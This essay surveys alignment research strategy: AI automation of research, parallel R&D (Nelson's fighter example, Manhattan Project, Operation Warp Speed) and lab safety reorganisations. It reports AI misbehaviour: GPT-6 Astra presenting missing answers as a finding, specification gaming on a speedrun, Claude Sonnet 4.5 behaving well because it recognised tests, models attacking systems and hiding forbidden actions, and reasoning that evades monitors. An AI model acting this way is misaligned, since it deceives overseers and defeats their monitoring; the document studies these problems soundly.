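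*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether leading models could invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper they had not seen. In the human technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The AIs used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time and achieved at most 15% of the human technique's improvement. This test is closer to what Nesov needs, but the models started from nothing, whereas he would give them a partly developed agenda.

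Epoch AI, the research group that ran that test, also tried having models do its own employees' work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in an October round, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models.

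A November round had similar results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. An AI that works this way on a half-finished alignment agenda may neatly extend whatever it was given, including the mistakes, as Charbel-Raphaël feared.

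The evidence from mathematics is more favorable to Nesov's view. OpenAI's October release included formal versions of many proofs, which a computer can check. The company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others. So AI could plausibly do much of the proving in agent foundations if people supply the right questions and check the results. But the field's main difficulty is finding definitions that fit real AI.

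Current evidence supports leaving well-specified problems from a slow agenda for AIs to solve. There is much less evidence that AIs could take a vague agenda and work out what it should have been about. This judgment may soon be out of date, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure.

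### Does cheap AI labour widen the search?

One expert attempt at a TasteVal task costs as much as about 32 attempts by Opus 5.5. Cheaper and faster trials let a field test more options before a deadline. They also weaken the argument from critical mass. Kidd thought alignment was short of research leads, while engineers were easier to find. If AI can do much of the engineering, a lead with an unusual idea may be able to test it without recruiting a team or joining an established agenda.

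But 32 attempts may repeat some of the same ideas. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes how two AI models tried to speed up the training of an image classifier. In every run, both models made most of their gains by shortening the training schedule from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. Both considered starting with smaller images, which was a better idea, but neither tried it. Another model, Fable, set a record by doing so. If a whole field relies on copies of one or two models, its researchers may behave like Weisberg and Muldoon's followers, who went over ground that others had already covered. Using several models might help, though these two made the same choice.

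AI labour may also add to the advantage of agendas with quick feedback. AI agents do best when the task is clear and someone can quickly score the result, as in much of iterative alignment. Those agendas could advance quickly while more conceptual ones make no progress.

Cheap AI labour probably lets the field test more agendas without producing many new ones. So far, most of the variety has to come from people. This supports part of Nesov's argument, since AIs seem least able to replace human ideas. A commenter on his post thinks a successful hand-off most needs a way to verify an approach and information about whether it could ultimately work. A small team working on a slow agenda might therefore do more good by clearly stating its assumptions, open problems and tests than by trying to get as far as possible on its own. The heavy engineering can wait, as Jurkovic suggests.

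### Whether short timelines deserve extra weight

Some people plan mainly for short timelines even though they aren't sure that AI will arrive soon. They argue that their work can achieve more in that case because few others are preparing for it and an AI takeover is more likely. Forethought uses the term "leverage" for the expected effect of someone's work given a particular timeline. It compares leverage across three timelines, in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is close to the first of these dates.

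For someone trying to prevent a takeover, the value of planning for a timeline is

probability of the timeline × reduction in takeover risk × value of the future if there is no takeover.

Arguments for short timelines usually concern the middle term, but Forethought adds that the last term may differ too. A very fast transition in 2027 could leave a handful of people in control of the world. A later one would give institutions more time to prepare, but also give authoritarian governments more time to catch up.

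Two Forethought researchers separately estimated the last term. On a scale where 1 is close to the best possible future, one valued the future at 0.21 on the 2027 timeline and 0.27 on the 2035 timeline. The other gave 0.044 and 0.068. Their estimates differ widely, but both are higher for the 2035 timeline, by 29% and 54%. A person would therefore need to be able to reduce takeover risk by roughly 30% to 50% more on the 2027 timeline to have more leverage there. Forethought says a slightly different model, or guesses made on another day, could easily have shown more leverage on the 2027 timeline.

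The probability of each timeline can also outweigh a difference in leverage. Suppose a researcher could cut takeover risk by two percentage points if AI arrives in 2027 and by one point if it arrives in 2035, and the future is worth 1.4 times as much in the second case. Multiplying risk reduction by value gives a leverage of 2 for 2027 and 1.4 for 2035. But if AI is twice as likely to arrive in 2035, planning for that year is worth more, at 2.8 against 2.

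Forethought concludes that the best timeline to plan for depends on what a person has to offer. Experienced researchers who can start immediately should probably focus on short timelines, because there may be no time to train anyone else. Funders probably have more leverage if they plan for dates nearer 2035, since that leaves time to fund new organisations, agendas and researchers. In alignment, many existing experts would then work on methods for current systems, while much of the money would go to slower agendas. People who want to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups that use AI, may do best to plan for 2045.

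The timeline also affects how well Nesov's hand-off would work, because it needs a period when AIs are good enough to do alignment research and people can still control them. Forethought expects that period to be short if full automation comes by 2027, and thinks a longer one is more likely if automation comes later. A slow agenda may therefore gain more from AI labour on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 one, even though Nesov was arguing for continuing such agendas when time is short.

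## Running rival approaches in parallel against a deadline

A short deadline can also be a reason to back more approaches. If nobody knows which design will work, and there is no time to try them one after another, an organisation can work on several at once and keep the best. Economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, argued for this in the 1950s after studying how the US Air Force developed weapons. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) reports that these economists objected to planners who tried to specify a whole weapon before development began. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) argues that parallel work made most sense when the Air Force wanted a large advance, did not know which alternative was best, and could build prototypes cheaply compared with the finished system.

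### Nelson's fighter aircraft

*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) retells and extends a simple example that Richard Nelson published in 1961. An air force wants a new fighter and has several designs that look equally promising. Building and flying a prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months, and reveals whether the design is good or poor. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months of development. A poor one also leads to a working fighter, but needs another $100 million and 50 months. Each design has a 40% chance of being good.

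With one prototype, the expected cost in millions of dollars is

10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = 90,

and the expected time in months is

20 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 50 = 58.

If the air force builds two prototypes at once, the chance that both designs are poor is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The expected cost is then

20 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100 = 88,

and the expected time is

20 + 0.64 × 20 + 0.36 × 50 = 50.8.

Building two prototypes is faster and cheaper than building one. The second costs $10 million, but it cuts the chance of having to develop a poor design by 24 percentage points, which saves $12 million on average.

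If each month of delay costs $1 million, three prototypes are best. The third raises the expected cost by $2.8 million and saves 4.3 months, while a fourth would add another $5.7 million and save only 2.6 months. Three remains the best number as long as a month of delay costs between about $0.65 million and $2.2 million.

Scherer points out that Nelson did not consider building the prototypes in series. The air force could test one design, abandon it if it is poor, and then test another. Suppose it tests at most three designs and develops the third whatever the result. It needs a second prototype 60% of the time and a third 36% of the time, so the expected cost is

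10 + 0.6 × 10 + 0.36 × 10 + 0.784 × 50 + 0.216 × 100 = 80.4.

This plan has an expected time of 65.7 months, 19 months longer than building three prototypes in parallel, and the same 78.4% chance of finding a good design. It costs about $10 million less because the air force often stops before the third prototype.

| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time | Total if a month's delay costs $1 million | Chance of finishing in 40 months |
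|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90m | 58 months | $148m | 40% |
| Two in parallel | $88m | 50.8 months | $138.8m | 64% |
| Three in parallel | $90.8m | 46.5 months | $137.3m | 78% |
| Four in parallel | $96.5m | 43.9 months | $140.4m | 87% |
| Up to three in series | $80.4m | 65.7 months | $146.1m | 40% |

The last column treats the development times as exact. With only 40 months, the air force has no time for a second round of prototypes, so the series plan is no better than a single prototype. If the deadline were 39 months away, even a hundred prototypes would not help, because a good design takes 40 months from start to finish. Parallel work protects against picking the wrong design, but it does not make an agenda that needs twenty years finish any sooner.

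### How many approaches, and when to wait

In Scherer's more general models, the best number of parallel projects rises with the value of a success. It also tends to rise as each project becomes less likely to succeed, but only if success is valuable enough. Suppose that in Nelson's example the chance of a design being good falls from 40% to 10%. If a month's delay costs $1 million, the best number of prototypes for the air force to build falls from three to one, because a second is too unlikely to help. If a month's delay costs $5 million, the best number rises from five to seven. Someone who thinks every alignment agenda is unlikely to succeed therefore has reason to back many of them only if success would be very valuable, which people worried about an AI takeover believe it would be.

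Most projects can run some trials in parallel and others in series. In one of Scherer's calculations, each trial costs $1,000 and has a 1% chance of success, and a success is worth $25,000 a year. If all the trials must happen in the first year, the most profitable number is 108, which gives a 66% chance of success. Someone with two years can plan up to 174 trials and skip the second batch if the first succeeds, which raises the chance of success to 83% and is much more profitable. A third or fourth year makes little further difference to profit. Where the deadline allows, a funder can therefore get most of the benefit of waiting by pausing once to look at the results.

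Waiting to start a project is more attractive when its team can learn from the mistakes of an earlier one. But Scherer finds a stronger case for running projects in parallel if teams can learn from one another while they work. The case is also stronger when a second success would add value, as it would if developers needed several safeguards. It is weaker when the approaches tend to succeed or fail together.

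Klein (1962), in *The Decision Making Problem in Development*, adds that an organisation must be able to learn a lot before spending most of the money. If it learned nothing until the end, parallel work would only be expensive insurance. A jet engine could run into serious trouble after its developer had spent $150 million. But a preliminary model costing perhaps $5 million to $15 million allowed much better predictions than a design study, so a developer could start several engines and stop the weaker ones early.

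In a comment published with Klein's paper, Scherer replied that developers usually found out early whether a weapon was technically feasible, but seldom learned much about its reliability or military usefulness until late. Alignment researchers may likewise learn last whether a method is reliable on much more capable models. Scherer also warned that parallel projects spread the best engineers too thin and can give managers more alternatives than they have time to judge.

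### The Manhattan Project

Advocates of parallel work often cite the Manhattan Project, whose leaders had to find a way to produce the uranium or plutonium for an atomic bomb. Scherer counts five approaches that had official support in 1942, each expected in May of that year to cost about $100 million. Four of them went into production. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* lists only four candidates that May: three ways to separate the rare isotope uranium-235 from ordinary uranium (gaseous diffusion, centrifuges and electromagnetic separation) and a reactor, then called a pile, that would make plutonium.

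James Conant, the chief scientific adviser, wrote that all five methods looked equally promising, but that some might produce results six months or a year sooner than others. Anyone who dropped two or three of them might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". He feared that Germany was up to a year ahead and that a three-month delay could be fatal. Hershberg also mentions a less noble reason in *Conant & the Bomb*, which is that Conant expected scientists whose methods lost support to complain to the country's leading physicists or to the public. President Roosevelt approved work on every method in June and asked only whether there was enough money.

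The rankings changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941, gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge looked best. By the following spring, electromagnetic separation was producing enriched samples, while engineers doubted that they could make the barrier needed for gaseous diffusion. In November 1942 the project cancelled the centrifuge because vibration kept breaking parts of the model. The gaseous diffusion team had not produced any uranium-235 either, but the project kept its method at a lower priority. The project's leaders then skipped pilot plants and took the remaining three methods straight to full scale.

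By spring 1944 the Manhattan Project was in trouble. Scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, learned that their favoured design would not work with plutonium. This "gun" design fired one piece of material into another, and plutonium from a reactor would start its chain reaction too early, which left the project without a design for a plutonium bomb. The gun design would still work with uranium, but none of the enrichment methods was enriching uranium enough, and the project did not have enough of it for a bomb.

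The leaders recovered partly because they had kept alternatives going. A small group at Los Alamos had been working on implosion, in which explosives crush a ball of plutonium. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, moved most of its resources to implosion within two weeks. He also stopped work on the plutonium gun in a way that would let staff resume it within a month if the new measurements proved wrong. For uranium, the project brought back thermal diffusion, a method its leaders had rejected at the start. They then used the methods in sequence instead of treating them as competitors. Thermal diffusion enriched the uranium slightly, gaseous diffusion enriched it further, and the electromagnetic plant completed the enrichment.

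Lenfle emphasises this change because most models of parallel work assume that managers choose one winner from a fixed list. Here the managers added an option, moved people between options and combined methods that had started as rivals. The combination worked because every plant produced the same substance at a different level of enrichment. Two alignment agendas whose assumptions cannot both be true will be harder to combine, though researchers may still be able to use parts of each.

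Los Alamos also studied a fusion bomb throughout the war, although Oppenheimer and his colleagues knew it would not be ready in time. A small theoretical group worked on it, with far fewer resources than the fission bombs received. So even a programme that spent lavishly on parallel work put most of its effort into several methods that might meet the deadline.

### Operation Warp Speed

The US government used a similar strategy for COVID-19 vaccines. The Department of Health and Human Services fact sheet *Explaining Operation Warp Speed* (2020) sets a target of 300 million doses by January 2021. Officials had picked 14 of the more than 100 candidates in development and were narrowing those to about seven for early clinical trials. Only the most promising would go on to large trials. Meanwhile, companies would start manufacturing on an industrial scale before they knew whether their vaccines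 worked. If a vaccine failed, the government would lose money, but no patient would receive a worse product.

The deadline helped determine which vaccine candidates were chosen. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the federal government's auditors, lists the criteria. A candidate needed good early data and a realistic chance of starting its final trials between July and November 2020. It also had to use a technology that could deliver more than 100 million doses by mid-2021. Officials wanted candidates from four technologies so that a problem with one would not make the whole programme fail, but they ended up supporting six candidates from three technologies.

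Regulators authorised two vaccines in December 2020, after trials in which each was about 95% effective. Both used messenger RNA, which no licensed vaccine had used before. The programme had also supported two candidates based on an established protein technology, and one had not begun its final trials by the end of January 2021. A government that had backed only the technology with the best track record might have waited longer for a vaccine.

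The programme still missed its production target by a wide margin, with 63.7 million doses released by January 31. The candidates were also less varied than the number of technologies suggests, because all six trained the immune system to recognise the same spike protein on the virus. If that protein had been the wrong choice, they could all have failed. But researchers had good evidence for this shared assumption. Moncef Slaoui, the programme's chief scientist, told Science (2020) that they had already learned how to construct the spike from work on two related coronaviruses.

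Neither programme shows how well backing a single approach would have worked. People also remember crash programmes that succeeded, so two famous successes are weak evidence about how often the strategy works. They are better evidence that early rankings can be wrong. Experts ranked the centrifuge near the top a year before they cancelled it, and the first two authorised vaccines used an unproven technology.

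### Why the bandit model gives different advice

A shorter horizon favors less exploration in the bandit problem, but urgency favors running more projects in Nelson's model, because the two models are based on different assumptions about how trials work and what counts as success.

In the earlier bandit example, a team with one attempt left should use the old method, which succeeds 50% of the time, and not the new one, which averages 45%. Now suppose the team can try both at once and needs just one success. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one works is

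1 − 0.5 × 0.55 = 72.5%.

The new method is worth trying even though it looks worse and the team will have no time to use what it learns. If the team had two rounds, and repeating a failed method would only produce the same failure, it could try the old method first and the new one only if the old one failed. Its chance of success would still be 72.5%, but it would need an average of 1.5 attempts instead of two. Extra time therefore lets this team run fewer methods in parallel. In the bandit problem, by contrast, extra time makes exploring more worthwhile, because the gambler has to play one machine at a time and wants to win on every play.

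Alignment has features of both models. Separate teams can work on different agendas at the same time, and the most important thing may be to have one adequate method or combination of methods when the first dangerous system arrives. That favours parallel work. But companies also use alignment methods on every model they release, so working on a weaker method means giving up some benefit now. And an individual researcher, like the gambler, can usually pursue only one agenda at a time. Parallel work is most attractive when a funder can hire another team without taking people from the first.

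### What alignment shares with these programmes

A history by the US Department of Energy describes the Manhattan Project in spring 1942 as having a clear goal, plenty of money and too little time. Alignment may share the shortage of time, although nobody knows when its deadline is. The Manhattan Project's leaders did not know their deadline either, because they could only guess how far the Germans had got. Uncertainty about timelines therefore does not by itself rule out the comparison.

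Alignment researchers worried about AI takeover share a broad aim but have no shared specification that an engineer could work to. Some smaller problems can be specified that precisely. For example, a company can ask for a monitor that catches a given share of sabotage attempts in a set of tests. Parallel teams could compete on that problem much as aircraft designers did.

Alignment most clearly lacks a decisive test. The vaccine programme could give candidate vaccines to tens of thousands of volunteers and count how many became ill. The Manhattan Project exploded an implosion bomb in the desert three weeks before using one. A failed test would have wasted scarce plutonium, but if an alignment method fails on the first AI capable of taking over, nobody may be able to try again. Testing on weaker models is safer, but a method that passes may still fail on stronger ones.

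Nelson's example can show how much this matters. Suppose prototypes of good designs always pass their test flights, but prototypes of poor designs pass half the time. If the air force builds two and develops one that passes, its chance of developing a good design rises only from 40% to 52%, instead of to 64%. Expected cost rises from $90 million to $94 million, and expected time falls from 58 months to 54.4. If each month of delay costs $1 million, the second prototype is no longer worth building. The problem may be worse in alignment, because Nelson's poor designs eventually become working fighters, while a poor alignment method might never work, and its developers might not notice.

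The comparison with the Manhattan Project holds better for money, at least for the largest AI companies, which could pay for many more alignment teams if they chose to. But they cannot quickly hire experienced people, whereas the Manhattan Project drew on much of American industry and several Nobel prizewinners. If two alignment agendas need the same few experts, the second team slows down the first. In Nelson's example, developing two prototypes takes less time on average than developing one only if building them together delays the test results by less than about seven months.

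Both historical programmes also had managers who could stop one project and move its resources to another. Lenfle considers this central authority indispensable, and *Maintaining Warp Speed* reports that vaccine developers preferred the programme's centralised leadership to the government's usual fragmented arrangements. Nobody has that authority over alignment research as a whole. The nearest equivalents are research leaders at the big AI companies, who can reassign staff and computing power only within their own company.

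## How frontier labs have divided their alignment work

In July 2023 OpenAI made an unusually concentrated bet on alignment. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike. The team had four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured, for use over the same four years.

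The plan was a response to a weakness in RLHF. People can score an answer only if they can tell whether it is good, and OpenAI expected that people could not do this reliably for systems much smarter than humans. The team therefore planned to build one AI about as good at alignment research as a human, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview from the same month, describes the goal as a "trustworthy" researcher that would solve the rest of the problem.

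Most of the team's planned work concerned that trust. To train the AI on tasks that people find hard to judge, the team would use AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems. It would also study how a model applies what it learned under supervision to tasks that nobody supervises. It would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside the model. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them.

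The plan used a broad set of methods, but it had only one route to success because every method served the same automated researcher. In Shimi's terms, OpenAI was pluralist about approaches but had settled on one way of making the problem concrete. It called superintelligence alignment "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and recruited accordingly, which left little room for agendas such as agent foundations. It described success as producing evidence and arguments that convinced both machine-learning and safety researchers. OpenAI did not say what evidence would be convincing, but few agendas describe success even in this much detail.

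### What became of the 20%

OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had in 2023. If the company had five times as much by 2027, the whole pledge would come to 4% of the new total.

About six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that it never received close to the promised 20% of computing power. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that the team got far less through the company's quarterly budgets, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. One source said nobody had ever defined how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of it in the fourth year. If it meant the latter, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it closed the team after ten months. The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's request for comment.

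Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other work. Sutskever had voted the previous November to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, who soon returned. Several of Kahn's sources said the shortage of computing power got worse after that, and that without Sutskever the team had nobody influential enough to argue for its share. Another said the team had been short of computing power from the beginning. Leike complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded with a description of an approach that put more weight on testing models in development and less on theoretical ways to make future models safe.

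The team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said it lacked the computing power for its more ambitious ideas. Its closure tells us very little about whether an automated alignment researcher was a promising approach, because the plan never received the promised resources and OpenAI did not cite any result that counted against it. The closure is better evidence that when only one team pursues an approach and relies on one senior person to protect it, an unrelated dispute can end the work. Kitcher's model leaves out this danger.

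### OpenAI after Superalignment

OpenAI's later safety teams did not last long either. The Next Web reports that the AGI Readiness team closed in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Mission Alignment, which The Next Web calls Superalignment's successor, lasted 16 months, until February 2026. In July 2026, OpenAI merged its safety organisation into research, and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, left.

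OpenAI next broke up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from new models, according to an August Financial Times report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. Calcalist, citing the same report, adds that the work continues, with different groups now responsible for cybersecurity and biological risks. Brockman said the change would bring "deeper integration" between safety, security and model development.

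There is a reasonable case for integration. As Jurkovic warned, companies may ignore research their leaders do not respect, and researchers who work alongside a model's developers have a better chance of getting a method adopted. But they are likely to spend their time on the next model, because their colleagues need help with it. A separate team can more easily keep working on a problem that will not arise for several years.

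None of these reorganisations seems to have followed from a research finding. Superalignment and AGI Readiness both closed when their leaders resigned. Dylan Scandinaro, who led Preparedness, stayed at the company but moved to work on the implications of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little human help. His new work is closer to the company's main research goal.

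OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This goal resembles the Superalignment plan, whose four years would have run out eight months earlier. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that it already had an automated "research intern", which could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

In 2023 OpenAI wanted to build an automated alignment researcher. It now wants one that will advance both deep learning and alignment, and argues that an automated AI researcher "can also be" an alignment researcher. But a system that speeds up both kinds of work may leave less time to finish the alignment work, as Teixeira feared. OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely and cannot assume that alignment will keep pace.

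Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, published an essay on these risks at the same time. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki thinks the strongest reason to train much smarter models quickly is to build defences against dangerous AI. But Pachocki also writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. Kahn calls the argument circular. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI can slow down when its safeguards fall behind, so it matters what happened when it tried.

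The pause in the summer of 2026 provides some evidence. Between July 20 and August 6, most of the computing power for reinforcement-learning experiments on Astra-class models went to runs that tested safety and security improvements. That is well above 20%, but it covers only 18 days and one kind of experiment. On August 7, OpenAI placed further restrictions on Astra. Over the following week, in the workloads OpenAI analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, and other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. OpenAI does not say how much of the replacement work concerned safety. It concludes that computing power restricted in one place naturally flows to other research, so a slowdown does not automatically give alignment researchers more of it.

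OpenAI's September account gives no figure for the share of staff or computing power that goes to alignment as a whole, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company now devotes more or less to alignment than it promised in 2023.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic chose a portfolio from the start. *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023) describes three kinds of scenario. In the optimistic ones, existing techniques such as RLHF are largely sufficient. In the intermediate ones, AI could cause a catastrophe, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic ones, alignment is essentially unsolvable and nobody should build very advanced AI.

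Anthropic did not know which of these scenarios was true, so it looked for work that would be useful in all of them. It wanted better techniques for making AI safe and better tests of how safe an AI is. If alignment is easy, the techniques would help developers and the tests would confirm that the techniques work. If it is hard but possible, the techniques might prevent a catastrophe, and the tests would show whether the risk was low enough. If it is impossible, the techniques' failure would be a warning, and the tests would provide evidence to persuade others to stop.

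Anthropic's portfolio differs from the one Krakovna had proposed six years earlier, in which separate teams would make different assumptions about what advanced AI would be like. Anthropic hedged mainly against alignment being harder than it looks, using methods it could try on the models it was training. This offers much less protection if the first dangerous AI is a new kind of brain-like learner. The part meant for pessimistic scenarios also works only if Anthropic recognises that its methods are failing and other companies believe its warning.

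How hard alignment is remained an open question inside Anthropic. In 2025 Hubinger opened his explanation of the difficulty with his colleague Chris Olah's graph of possible difficulty levels. The division of labour has also stayed fairly close to the 2023 split between techniques and tests. *Alignment*, the alignment team's page as of November 2026, lists two strands. One develops methods and data for training the company's Claude models, including work on the character Claude should have. The other tests models and manages the risks of unexpected behaviour.

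However, much of the team's current work is on failures that have already happened, whereas the 2023 portfolio had to prepare for failures that might happen one day. The team's recent publications include an assessment of cybersecurity incidents and an October 2026 report on things Claude did, during tests and internal use, that nobody intended.

### Google DeepMind's "anytime" measures

Google DeepMind gave perhaps the clearest account of why a lab might prefer methods that are ready soon. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) are very unsure when powerful AI will arrive but think it plausible by 2030. They therefore want an "anytime" approach, one whose safeguards the company could put in place quickly if it suddenly needed them, so they favour methods that developers can easily add to current training. They acknowledge that other approaches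 might give stronger theoretical guarantees but doubt that these will be ready in time. They expect more ad hoc, empirical approaches to be ready sooner, though with "rough edges".

DeepMind makes another, equally important assumption, which it calls approximate continuity. It expects no large jump in general capabilities as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually. AI could still improve very fast in calendar time, because AI systems that do research might make research effort grow faster. But if the improvement comes in modest steps, DeepMind can test and correct its safeguards at each step before the next one. It can also prepare for the next few steps and leave more powerful systems until later.

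The plan therefore covers AI that matches or exceeds the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. It sets aside risks that only superintelligence would bring, and goal drift, in which a system's aims change over time. In 2023, OpenAI had instead aimed its alignment work at superintelligence, because it was unsure how fast AI would develop and preferred the harder target.

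Shah and colleagues propose two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers first try to train a model with good aims, using AI to help people judge its work. In case this fails, they also treat the model as an untrusted insider, restricting its access and monitoring what it does. The two defences complement each other, like the two monitors in the earlier example, and help most if they fail in different ways. Shah and colleagues are therefore wary of training the model against the monitor's warnings, which could teach it to hide bad behaviour, as in Jha and colleagues' example of written reasoning.

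Krakovna was one of the paper's core contributors. The paper states its assumptions and explains what follows from each, though it does not follow the 2017 advice to work from several incompatible ones. A single lab can sensibly work this way as long as somebody else works on the possibility of discontinuous progress.

### Two interpretability teams change course

DeepMind and Anthropic also invested in a slower agenda. Their interpretability teams wanted to reverse-engineer neural networks more or less completely. Both teams have since prioritized other work.

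Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced its change in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The paper explains that the team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features, each ideally with a clear meaning. Researchers judged these tools by how accurately they could reconstruct the original activity from a small number of features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how useful the improvements were.

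The team learned more when it tested the tools on practical tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built on these features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one, but this was mostly false. The tools also performed poorly when researchers used them to make a model unlearn things. They did help to discover unexpected features of a model, but the team decided they were not useful enough to justify the field's investment in them.

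An experiment at Anthropic supported the same conclusion. When the company ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Jack Lindsey's team found a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with being tested and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8%. The researchers had fixed an important test without understanding most of what the model was doing, using a pattern obtained from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better.

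Google DeepMind's team now wants to validate its projects on a "proxy task", a measurable problem on today's models that stands in for a problem on future ones. Researchers may still explore out of curiosity, but the team aims to look for such a task after only about two weeks, and to move on if it cannot find one. The team recognises that a proxy can mislead. For example, a lie detector might work perfectly on models that admit in writing that they are about to lie, but miss those that deceive more carefully.

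Short timelines are only part of the team's reasoning. It particularly values work that pays off within two to five years, but it would want frequent feedback even if human-level AI were 20 years away. The team had also made a prediction, tested it and acted on the result, which makes this the clearest case at any of the three labs of research results leading to a change. The results count most strongly against one tool. The team accepts that complete reverse-engineering might still succeed with more time and money, and describes it as "one bet among several". Its advice addresses Kitcher's question of where one more researcher would do the most good, in this case within interpretability, but the answer changes if many researchers follow the same advice at once.

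Anthropic's team went in the same direction a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now focuses on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of how models work had proved difficult, and Anthropic also needed interpretability for urgent problems. Claude and other models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what the models had been "thinking" at the time.

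The other urgent problem was that the reasoning models write out as they work was becoming less useful to developers as a warning sign. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor through its written reasoning than its predecessor. Pachocki makes the same complaint in his essay. Tools for examining a model's internal activity directly could partly replace written reasoning as a way to monitor models.

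One such tool translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of a model. One copy describes a piece of internal activity in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, so the description has to carry information about the activity. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method found cases where the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this.

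The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, however, so a description could be fluent and wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main examples with other methods. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools of this kind in production, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be its main defence.

Although Anthropic changed its plan, the team still does basic research on how models think and how they generalise from training. Its earlier, ambitious agenda did not reach its goal, but the investment still looks useful because it trained researchers to work with a model's internals. That work became urgent when models' written reasoning became less informative. A funder who judged the agenda only by its original goal would have missed this benefit.

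### Why the labs changed their plans

| Decision | What lost priority | Reason the lab gave | What seems to have driven it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI closes Superalignment (2024) | A separate team for superintelligence | Closer testing of current models | Departures and competition for computing power |
| OpenAI reorganises Preparedness (2026) | A single team for catastrophic risks | Closer integration with model development | Management's view of how to organise safety work |
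| DeepMind adopts "anytime" measures (2025) | Slower theoretical work and risks specific to superintelligence | Powerful AI is plausible by 2030 | Forecasts |
| DeepMind's interpretability team turns pragmatic (2025) | Sparse autoencoders and complete reverse-engineering | Little progress and poor results on practical tasks | Research results, with some weight on short timelines |
| Anthropic's interpretability team turns to near-term safety (2026) | Full explanation of networks as the main aim | Weaker monitoring and real incidents | Research results and problems with current models |

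The last column is a judgment based on uneven evidence. Anonymous insiders described what happened to Superalignment, while the interpretability teams gave the reasons for their own two decisions. A team that changed course partly to help its company with a product would still be more likely to emphasise the scientific reasons in public. OpenAI may therefore look less guided by evidence than its competitors partly because more people have talked to reporters about it.

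Even so, the reason a team stops working on a method matters to the case for delaying consensus. A method's failure in a fair test should influence other funders. But when a team closes because its leader resigned, the field learns almost nothing about the method, and another funder might reasonably pick it up.

### Whether three labs make a diverse field

Only OpenAI appears to have publicly promised a fixed share of its computing power to alignment, so outsiders mostly have to infer the labs' priorities from what they publish. Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams did this in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024). They found 80 papers on safe AI development that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them into nine approaches.

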